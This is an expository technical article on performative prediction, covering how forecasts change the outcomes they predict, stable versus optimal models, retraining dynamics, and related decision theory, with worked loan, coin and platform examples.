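# Predictions that change what they predict: designing a learned predictor as a decision maker

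## When a prediction is also an action

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it forecasts. In the standard example, a bank trains a model on past loans to estimate each applicant's chance of default. If an applicant's estimate is high, the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes her payments harder to meet and default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2021), which lists the loan example along with traffic forecasts that change traffic, crime maps that redirect police patrols, and stock-price forecasts that trigger trades.

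A forecast can change an outcome when the people who act on it can affect that outcome. Weather is the usual example of an outcome they can't affect. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70%, people take umbrellas, but that doesn't change whether it rains. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on the subject, count weather among the areas where such feedback is less common. Forecasts of natural events can still change what happens, though. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents something that does. A bank's decisions affect its borrowers, so each number that the bank's model outputs both describes an applicant's prospects and helps to set them.

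### The terms, worked on one loan

Some invented figures make the vocabulary concrete. Suppose the applicant would default with probability 10% at the bank's cheapest rate, and that the rate climbs with her score, so that an output of $p$ leads to a default probability of

$$f(p) = 0.10 + 0.4p.$$

The *report* is the output that the predictor shows a user, such as "20%". The *response map* $f$ is the function that takes each report to the distribution of outcomes that follows. Here, a report of 20% leads to default with probability 18%. A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action, which for a predictor is the report. "Report the share of similar past borrowers who defaulted" and "report 5% for everybody" are both policies.

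A *fixed point* is a report that is correct given that the predictor made it, so that $f(p) = p$. A report of 10% would be correct if the bank charged its lowest interest rate, but the bank responds to that report by charging a little more, and the applicant then defaults with probability 14%. A report of 14% leads to a default probability of 15.6%. The report and the default probability agree only at one sixth, about 16.7%.

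*Loss* measures how far a report was from the outcome. Squared loss is $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability of default and $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so a report of 20% has a loss of 0.64 if the applicant defaults and 0.04 if she repays. *Expected loss* is the average of these losses weighted by their probabilities. With an 18% chance of default, it is about 0.15. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster's expected loss is lowest when it reports its true belief, provided that the report cannot affect the outcome.

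A predictor is *calibrated* if the event happens in 20% of the cases where it reports 20%, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Even a model that gives every applicant the overall default rate meets this standard. But the bank's model can fit the old loans perfectly and still be miscalibrated on the new ones, because it learned from people who borrowed at different interest rates.

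A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps to bring about what it forecasts, and a *self-defeating* one helps to prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. In the first, a hospital model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted after discharge, the staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays at home. A hospital that checked both models against its records could easily misjudge them. It would credit the mortality model with correctly predicting deaths the model had helped to cause, and the readmission model would seem to have raised false alarms about patients it had helped to keep out of hospital.

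### The assumption inside supervised learning

Supervised learning, the usual way to build such models, adjusts a set of parameters $\theta$ until the model does well on examples. Each example $Z$ pairs some features (income, past debts) with an outcome (default or repayment). The best parameters are the ones with the least expected loss:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SL}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

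Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average, and the subscript $Z \sim D$ means that the examples come from a distribution $D$. The assumption is that $D$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the same applicants will arrive with the same chances of default whichever model the bank deploys. This is about right for a model that reads handwritten digits, since its output does not change which digit was written. It also holds for the bank as long as the model is only run on old files.

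Once the bank sets interest rates with the model, the expected loss that it actually incurs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. $D(\theta)$ is the response map for a whole model: the distribution of applicants and outcomes that follows when the bank deploys parameters $\theta$. The parameters now appear twice, and a change in them does two things. It alters how well the model fits a given population, and it alters the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, draw the consequence that there are now two ways to be good at prediction. A model can fit people as they are, which is learning in the ordinary sense, or it can move them to where they are easier to predict. They call the latter steering, and the word also serves more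 broadly for choosing a report because of the outcome it produces.

### The old quarrel over public forecasts

Economists knew about this problem long before there were learned predictors. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. He thought this difficulty affected predictions about the social world in general.

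The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948). His best-known example is a bank run. A rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail, so depositors hurry to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because, like every bank, it does not keep all its deposits in cash.

Morgenstern's argument has a gap, because a forecast can change the outcome and still come true if the forecaster knows how readers will respond and allows for it in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) made this reply for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon made it the same year for elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones. They assumed that perfect private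 prediction is possible and asked whether perfect public prediction is then possible too. They held that the response map would then be knowable, since anyone who can predict people privately must already know how they form expectations and act on them.

For a single probability the argument needs only a pencil:

1. Draw a square, with the report $p$ running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability $f(p)$ up the side. Correct reports are the points on the diagonal, where the two are equal.
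2. At the left edge the report is 0. Whatever follows has a probability of at least 0, so the curve starts on the diagonal or above it.
3. At the right edge the report is 1. Whatever follows has a probability of at most 1, so the curve ends on the diagonal or below it.
4. If $f$ is continuous, the pencil never leaves the paper, and it cannot get from the start to the end without touching the diagonal. Where it touches, $f(p) = p$.

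This follows from applying the intermediate value theorem to $f(p) - p$, which is at least 0 at the left endpoint and at most 0 at the right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The result also covers self-defeating forecasts, the kind that worried Morgenstern. Suppose that a road jams with probability $0.8 - 0.6p$ when a traffic service reports a jam with probability $p$, because warned drivers go another way. A report of 80% is far too high, since it leaves only a 32% chance of a jam, but a report of 50% is accurate because it leaves a chance of exactly 50%.

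### What continuity hides

Harel thinks that self-defeating reactions do make some predictions impossible. He calls the theorem "logically impeccable" but questions its assumptions, especially continuity, and collects several objections from earlier critics. Votes come in whole numbers, so in a town with ten voters and two candidates, each candidate's share can take only eleven values. Newspapers round their polls. Shoppers treat a price of $40 quite differently from $39.99.

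These objections are not equally serious for a predictor that reports probabilities. The one about whole votes mostly doesn't apply, since ten voters who each lean a little more or a little less can produce any probability of victory, even though they cannot produce every vote share. The objection about thresholds is serious, and thresholds are common where institutions use predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff. Suppose, similarly, that a hospital arranges follow-up care for every patient with a reported readmission risk of 30% or more, and that the care cuts a patient's risk from 40% to 15%. Any report below 30% leads to a risk of 40%, and any report of 30% or more leads to a risk of 15%, so no single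 number is correct.

If the bank charges more above a cutoff, the curve jumps upward there but still meets the diagonal somewhere, as does any map from [0,1] to itself whose only breaks are upward jumps. The curve can miss the diagonal only by jumping downward across it. Self-defeating reactions therefore cause the difficulty, as Morgenstern suspected, but only when they are abrupt. Readers who set out to falsify a forecast are an extreme case, which Harel calls vicious.

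It is less clear how often this happens in real economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". The qualifier matters because one can prove that a correct forecast exists without knowing how to find it.

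Perdomo supplies much of what was missing, provided the predictor is allowed to randomise. His example has a discontinuity like the hospital's. After a report $p$ of at most one half, the event happens with probability $p + 0.01$, and after a higher report it happens with probability $p - 0.01$, so every fixed report is off by a percentage point. If the predictor instead tosses a fair coin to choose between one half and a slightly higher number, the errors cancel and the average report equals the average outcome. This is a slightly relaxed form of calibration, because checking each of the two reports separately would still reveal a one-point error. But if the two reports are close enough, no test that treats nearly equal reports nearly alike can detect the error. Perdomo also shows how to find such predictors from experience, by running an online forecasting algorithm against the outcomes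 its own reports produce. With bounded outcomes and a suitable algorithm, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, however irregular the response map is.

### Correct forecasts that are bad

When the response map is smooth, at least one report is correct by the crossing argument, but there may be several. In Merton's bank run, for example, suppose depositors respond to a published probability of failure $p$ so that the bank then fails with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. That curve meets the diagonal at 0, one half and 1. An analyst will therefore be right whether they announce that the bank is safe or that it is doomed. Both reports have an expected loss of zero, so no measure of accuracy can be used to choose between them, although depositors care a great deal which one they get. A report of "fifty-fifty" is also correct, and perfectly calibrated in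 the long run, but it has an expected loss of one quarter and gives no one useful information.

Perdomo's example is worse, because the calibrated predictor is less accurate than a miscalibrated one. The coin-tossing predictor stays near one half and has an expected squared loss of about one quarter, close to the highest possible on that problem. A predictor that always reports 0 is miscalibrated, since the event then happens 1% of the time, but its expected loss is only 0.01. Its loss is low because reporting 0 makes the outcome easy to forecast. Whether that counts as better forecasting depends on what the forecast is for, which the 1954 theorem does not address.

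### Three answers for a designer

People who build predictors disagree about what to do with this influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe Khosrowi's distinction between an appraisal view, which treats the influence as potentially valuable, and a mitigation view, which tries to counteract it by modelling how people respond. Khosrowi objects that under the appraisal view, values may distort a model until nobody should believe it, and that under the mitigation view, a designer may lose benefits the influence could have brought.

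There are three ways to design a learned predictor, and each leads to a different number for the same applicant in the loan example above. The first is to make the predictor accurate given its effects. It then reports 16.7%, the figure that comes true once the bank has acted on it, regardless of whether another report would have left the applicant better off. The second is to have the predictor choose its effects. If its designer wants as few defaults as possible, it reports 0%, which gets the applicant the lowest interest rate and a 10% chance of default. This report is false, and someone has to decide whose interests it should serve, since the bank might prefer a different outcome.

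The remaining answer is for the predictor to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its report, and for its designer to try to ensure that training never rewards it for the effects of its reports. Suppose the bank has a standard rate for applicants without a score, and that she would default with probability 12% at this rate. The predictor then reports 12%. This figure will be wrong for her as soon as the bank uses it to set a different rate.

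## The loss a model incurs on the data it creates

For one applicant, a correct report is a point where a curve crosses a diagonal. But a bank deploys one model for all its applicants, and a model with a handful of parameters usually can't be exactly right about every one of them. The bank can only ask for the least loss on the data that its own model brings about. That request is ambiguous, and Perdomo and colleagues make it precise by putting two models into the formula:

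$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta').$$

The decoupled performative risk, $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$, is the expected loss of a model $\theta'$ on data shaped by the deployed model $\theta$. If the bank used $\theta$ last year and its analysts now test $\theta'$ on last year's records, this is the loss they should expect to measure. The performative risk is the case where the two models are the same, $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$.

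A *performatively stable* model has the least loss on the data from its own deployment. A *performatively optimal* model has the least performative risk:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}},\theta'), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta).$$

Stability holds the data fixed while the candidate model varies, whereas optimality lets the data change with the model. Analysts can test for stability by refitting the model on the data they already have and checking whether they get the same model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that optimality is much harder to certify. The analysts would have to compare their model's loss with the loss every other model would incur on the data it would itself produce, and the bank sees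 those data only if it deploys that other model.

### A coin that leans towards its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a feature $X$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The model reports a probability of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the coin then lands heads with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

The number $\mu$ is the coin's bias without a report, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the report shifts that bias. With squared loss, a model fitted to coins unaffected by reports has $\theta = \mu$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

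The figures in the table are calculated from these formulas with $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, for a coin with $X = +1$. Coins with $X = -1$ are mirror images and have the same losses.

| Model | θ | Report | True chance of heads | Variance of outcome | Squared error of report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
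| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points and still has the lowest loss, because expected squared loss has two parts. If the report is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the loss is $q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$. The first term is the variance of the outcome, which is largest for a fair coin and zero for a certain one. The second is the squared error of the report. At the stable model this error is zero, and a slight overstatement barely raises it because the gap between $p$ and $q$ is squared. The same overstatement pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which lowers the variance by more than the squared error rises. The optimum is the point where overstating further would add as much squared error as it removes variance.

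As in the bank run, the optimum therefore steers towards outcomes that are easy to predict, whether they are good or bad. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's chance of default was $0.10 + 0.4p$. Reporting 0% gives the least expected squared loss and also her lowest chance of default. For a riskier applicant, whose chance of default is $0.50 + 0.4p$, the fixed point is 83.3%, but reporting 100% gives the least expected loss. She then defaults with probability 90%, compared with 50% at the bank's lowest rate.

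### Retraining, round by round

Few organisations set out to find either kind of model. They deploy one, notice that it has drifted out of line with the data, and train it again. Perdomo and colleagues formalise the habit as repeated risk minimisation:

1. Deploy the current model $\theta_t$.
2. Collect data from $D(\theta_t)$.
3. Fit the model with the least loss on those data, $\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\theta')$.
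4. Deploy $\theta_{t+1}$ and start again.

In the coin example, each round sets $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$. The sequence that starts from the static model is 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496, and each round cuts the distance to the stable value of 0.25 by a factor of five.

If somebody deployed the optimum, $\theta = 1/3$, retraining would also move the model away from it. On the data that follow from the optimum, the best fit is $\theta = 0.267$, whose loss is 0.179 against 0.183 for the deployed model. An analyst would take this for an improvement, but once deployed, the new model pulls the coin less strongly and its loss is 0.186, which is worse than that of the model it replaced.

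The convergence theorem has three conditions:

- $D$ is $\varepsilon$-*sensitive*: moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is $\beta$-*smooth*: its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point.
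- The loss is $\gamma$-*strongly convex*: as a function of the parameters it is a bowl with curvature at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so it has no flat stretches.

To prove this, suppose the deployed model moves by $d$. The data then move by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the gradient of the expected loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since this loss has curvature at least $\gamma$, the model that minimizes it moves by at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together. Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the coin example, $\beta = \gamma = 2$, so the factor is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which matches the fivefold shrinkage above.

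Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is needed by giving a counterexample for dropping it. A linear loss has no curvature, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. With parameters between $-1$ and $1$, loss $\beta y\theta$ and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$, retraining jumps between $1$ and $-1$ forever, however weak the feedback is. A loss with a kink can cause the same jumping. When the feedback is too strong, retraining can diverge. If the outcome is $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is squared error, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ each round adds one to $\theta$ and no stable model exists. Above 1 a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it. If the response jumps, as with the hospital's cutoff, $D$ doesn't meet the sensitivity condition. For example, if the outcome is 0 after any report of one half or more, and 1 after anything lower, retraining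 alternates between 0 and 1.

These conditions cover the worst case and can be stricter than a real problem needs. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants adjust three of ten features to lower their scores. They retrained the model with one small gradient step per round. This converged when applicants responded weakly, even though every sensitivity they tested was above the limit in the corresponding theorem. It diverged when applicants responded strongly.

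Conformal prediction puts intervals around forecasts so that the intervals contain the outcome with a chosen frequency. It ordinarily relies on new data resembling the data used to set the intervals. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of feedback determines both whether retraining converges and whether that frequency can be guaranteed at the equilibrium.

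### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Retraining at best delivers stability, so it matters how much an organisation loses by stopping there. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, with $\theta$ kept between 0 and one half so that every report is a valid probability, $L_z = 1$ and the bound is 0.2. The true distance is 0.083.

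The bound is useful only when its right-hand side is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case where the bound is uninformative and the stable model is the worst one available. In a one-parameter version, the data point is always $z = \varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the deployed model's parameter. The loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, whose first term is lower when the model's parameter has the same sign as the data. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and parameters between $-1$ and $1$, retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each round and so converges to 0, consistent with the theorem. But the performative risk is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends. Each round of retraining therefore makes the deployed model worse, even though the new model always beats the old one when analysts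 test them on data collected under the old model.

In this family of examples, that happens whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Feedback in that range is weak enough for retraining to converge but strong enough to make steering more valuable than fitting. A developer who sees retraining converge has therefore learned very little about whether the model is good.

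### Aiming at the optimum directly

The obvious alternative is to minimise the performative risk itself. Gradient descent needs the slope of that risk, and since $\theta$ appears in two places, the slope has two terms. Writing $p_\theta$ for the probability density of $D(\theta)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(Z;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Z)\big].$$

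The term with $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the ordinary training gradient, which we can estimate from the current data. The term with $\log p_\theta$, the steering term, is the rate at which the expected loss changes because changing $\theta$ changes the data. At the coin's stable model, the ordinary gradient is zero and the steering term is $-0.1$, so a slightly larger $\theta$ would lower the risk. Retraining stops at the stable model because it uses only the ordinary gradient.

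To estimate the steering term, a developer has to know how the data would respond to a different model. A single deployment doesn't provide that information, but the developer can get it by deploying several models and comparing the results. In the coin example, $\theta = 0$ gives heads 70% of the time and $\theta = 0.2$ gives 74%, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the optimum is $1/3$. For larger problems, Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the response map from trial deployments, then minimising the risk as if the estimate were exact.

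Trial deployments need a lot of data, though. With a thousand flips under each model, the standard error of that four-point difference is about two points, so the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 give or take 0.1, and the calculated optimum could easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. Comparing $\theta = 0$ with $\theta = 0.5$ cuts the error in $\varepsilon$ to about 0.04, but it exposes people to a much more extreme model.

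Even if the loss is bowl-shaped for any fixed data, the performative risk may not be, and a search that moves downhill could stop at a poor model. Miller and colleagues found a condition that helps rule this out, which they call *mixture dominance*. Take any two models and deploy one halfway between them. Any fixed model's average loss on the resulting data must be no higher than on an even mixture of the data from the original two, and the same must hold for other proportions. If this holds along with the three conditions for retraining, the performative risk has curvature of at least $\gamma - 2\varepsilon\beta$. It is therefore convex when $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, which is half the limit for retraining. For the coin, the formula gives 1.2, which equals the curvature of its risk.

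For some problems, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the margin of an election, where a forecast of a landslide keeps some voters at home. The risk is convex in this case if the parameters only add a linear shift to the margin and the loss is squared error. Fybish and Susnjak list later methods, including performative gradient descent, which estimates the full gradient and often does better than methods that aim at stability. Another method, distributionally robust optimisation, allows for error in the assumed response map. All of these approaches require more of a developer than retraining, which works without any model of the response.

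### Strong feedback

For several years, little was known about what could be done once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ passed 1. Retraining might fail there, and it was unclear whether a better algorithm could succeed. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This puts it in the same class as finding Nash equilibria in general games. A solution exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general, and most computer scientists doubt that there is any. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. These simple cases are hard because the parameters must stay within set limits. Without limits, one could find the stable model by solving a system of linear equations.

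Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the deployer randomise over several models. Their argument uses *regret*, the total loss of the models deployed so far minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero even if an adversary chooses each round's data after seeing the model. A population that reacts to the model cannot cause more regret than such an adversary. So if the deployer picks at random from all the models the algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable up to the average regret, for any response map.

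In the jumping example, retraining on only the latest round makes the report alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all the data collected so far, starting from a report of 1, produces the reports 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, which approach 1/2. Each report is still wrong by about 1/2, because the outcome is always 0 or 1, but no fixed report would have done better on the same data.

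Farina and Perdomo's conclusion that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback is true in a limited sense. The guarantee is about an average over the whole run, so individual models may keep cycling. It also compares the mixture of models with alternatives on data that the mixture produced. Stability has the same weakness, and Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk. A bank that used such a mixture would also give identical applicants different scores depending on which model was drawn.

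### What survives many rounds

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different approach to strong feedback and asks what information remains in a model after many rounds of retraining. He assumes that the average outcome is a sum of two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \alpha f^*(X) + \beta h(X),$$

where $h$ is the deployed predictor and $f^*$ is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on it. (Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss.) On a video platform, $f^*$ might be a video's quality and $Y$ the time a visitor spends watching it, which rises with predicted watch time because the platform shows promising videos more prominently. The coin fits the same formula once reports and outcomes are measured from one half, with $\alpha = \mu$ and feedback $\varepsilon$.

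Hardt gives the example of clicks that are 90% due to a platform's own ranking and 10% due to quality. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, retraining on squared loss converges to $f^*$, but slowly. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine tenths of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't settle, and Hardt adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. The update becomes

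$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$, to a multiple of $f^*$. The ranking of the videos is then right even though the predicted times are wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\delta = 4$, for instance, the predictions settle at $f^*/3$ while the actual outcomes average $5f^*/3$, five times as much.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation of this kind can be "destructive" because it may eliminate meaningful equilibria. In this example it removes the accurate equilibrium, but that may be no loss. Without the penalty, the only stable predictor is $-f^*$. If quality and watch time are measured relative to the average, that predictor ranks the videos from worst to best, and its forecasts are all correct because promoting the bad videos raises their watch time by more than their low quality lowers it. A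 platform that cares about quality should therefore prefer the inaccurate predictor.

The optimistic result about rankings depends on feedback being equally strong for every item, which seems unlikely on a real platform. When Hardt lets the strength vary, the stable prediction for item $x$ is $\alpha(x)f^*(x)/(1-\beta(x))$. Suppose one video has a quality term $\alpha(x)f^*(x)$ of 1 and feedback $\beta(x)$ of 0.5, while another has a quality term of 0.8 and feedback of 0.8. Their stable predictions are 2 and 4, so the worse video ranks first indefinitely.

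Under constant linear feedback, Hardt's formulas also let a developer calculate where retraining will end from three successive models. The coin's first three are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The second step is a fifth of the first, so the feedback $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and the stable value is $(0.24 - 0.2 \times 0.2)/(1 - 0.2) = 0.25$. The numerator is $\mu$, and $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ together also give the optimum of $1/3$. In this simple setting, a developer who kept the records of two rounds of retraining could therefore do better than retraining. The calculation fails if the environment is also changing for other reasons, because the records then mix those changes with the ones the model causes.

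Training language models partly on text from earlier models is another case of this loop. Hardt treats fresh human text as the stable signal. If each new model trains only on new data, 10% of it human text and 90% output from the latest model, its distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth per round, so 22 rounds again remove nine tenths of it. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to the pool in the same proportions, the distance shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds, and the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds. Keeping old data, which stopped the swings in the jumping example, preserves early mistakes here. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can make rare kinds of text disappear when models train on their own output.

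*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) changes the retraining step so that each round fits the model to the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one. The paper shows that this version also brings successive models closer together.

### Other deployers, and populations that remember

The original framework assumes that one organisation deploys one model at a time and that the response map never changes, so deploying the same model in March and in October must produce the same distribution of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the environment as reacting to each model as though it were the first. These assumptions don't fit a market that has several lenders, or borrowers who are still paying off last year's loans.

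When several organisations deploy models, each one's data depend on all of them, as when rival navigation apps send drivers down the same roads. According to Farina and Perdomo, the earliest convergence results for this case required the combined feedback to be small, with the squares of the deployers' $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ values summing to less than 1. If each value were 0.3, the condition would hold for at most eleven deployers. Farina and Perdomo's own result does not need this condition. If every deployer runs a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint choices is stable, meaning that none of them would have done better on average by switching to a single fixed model on the same data.

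For memory, they describe a rule that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced in 2022, in which the population moves only part of the way towards its new state each round:

$$D_t = (1-w)\,D_{t-1} + w\,D(\theta_t).$$

With $w = \tfrac12$, and starting from undisturbed coins, retraining now gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.232, 0.239. It still converges to 0.25, but the remaining distance shrinks by only 40% a round instead of 80%. Lee and Zrnic (2026) studied a variant in which part of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee covers both rules, and any other dependence on past models, but it is then only a guarantee that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arrived.

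Memory is a bigger problem for a developer looking for the optimum. Suppose the developer tries $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.2$, each for one round on undisturbed coins. Heads come up 70% and 72% of the time, because only half of the response has arrived. The developer concludes that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and calculates an optimum of 0.25, but the best model to leave in place is $1/3$.

One remedy is to model the delay. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) includes an algorithm for outcomes that depend on every earlier deployment. For the first four rounds, it deploys one of two extreme predictions at random. It then estimates the strength and speed of the response together, and chooses each later prediction to minimise the total future loss, giving later rounds less weight. The extreme predictions make the response easier to measure, but a bank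 using this method would begin by giving real applicants extreme scores chosen at random.

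## The decision theory of beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers study a version of this problem in which the predictor is a person and the report is one of her beliefs. They call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 to 1, like a probability. On one influential view, credences are good to the extent that they are accurate, and the other rules of rational belief hold because following them helps a person to be accurate. Defenders of this view argue for those rules by adapting decision theory. They keep its states of the world but replace possible acts with possible credences, and utility with a measure of accuracy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, 2011). A common measure is the Brier score, the squared loss averaged over everything the person has an opinion about.

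This causes problems when adopting a credence changes whether the belief is true, because a person can then become more accurate by changing the facts as well as by matching their credence to them.

### Savage's assumption and how to drop it

In the theory that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$\sum_s c(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the person's credence in the state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is how much she values the result of doing $a$ in that state. The weights $c(s)$ are the same for every act, so Savage required the probabilities of states to be independent of acts. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, show what happens without that requirement. A cook divides the future into two states, one where she eats well tonight and one where she goes hungry. In either state she is better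 off with the oven off, because she saves gas. The formula therefore tells her never to cook dinner. Supervised learning relies on the same assumption when it treats the distribution $D$ as independent of the model.

Decision theorists have replaced the weights in two main ways. *Evidential* choice weights each state by its probability given that the person performs the act:

$$\sum_s c(s\mid a)\,U(a,s).$$

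*Causal* choice weights each state by how probable it would be if she were to perform the act, which Konek and Levinstein write with a double bar:

$$\sum_s c(s\,\|\,a)\,U(a,s).$$

The Kennedy assassination illustrates the difference between two kinds of conditional. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, somebody else almost certainly did. But it doesn't follow that somebody else would have killed him if Oswald had not. Evidential choice relies on the first kind of conditional, and causal choice on the second.

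Richard Jeffrey proposed a further test. An act is *ratifiable* if a person who learned that she had chosen it would have no reason to switch. To write this in causal terms, let each $k$ be a complete account of what every available act would bring about. Then $a$ is ratifiable if, for every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_k c(k\mid a)\,U(a,k)\;\ge\;\sum_k c(k\mid a)\,U(b,k).$$

Both sides use the opinions she would have after choosing $a$. The test matters when choosing an act gives her news about her situation.

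### Greaves's cases

Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, asked what such rules recommend when the act is adopting a credence and only accuracy has value. Her cases are easy to solve by hand when squared error measures accuracy.

In *Promotion*, Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the job is $x$, her chance of getting it is $1-x$. Her expected squared error is

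$$(1-x)(1-x)^2 + x\cdot x^2 = 1 - 3x + 3x^2,$$

which is least at $x = 1/2$. That is also the only credence that equals the chance it produces, so the best report and the correct one coincide.

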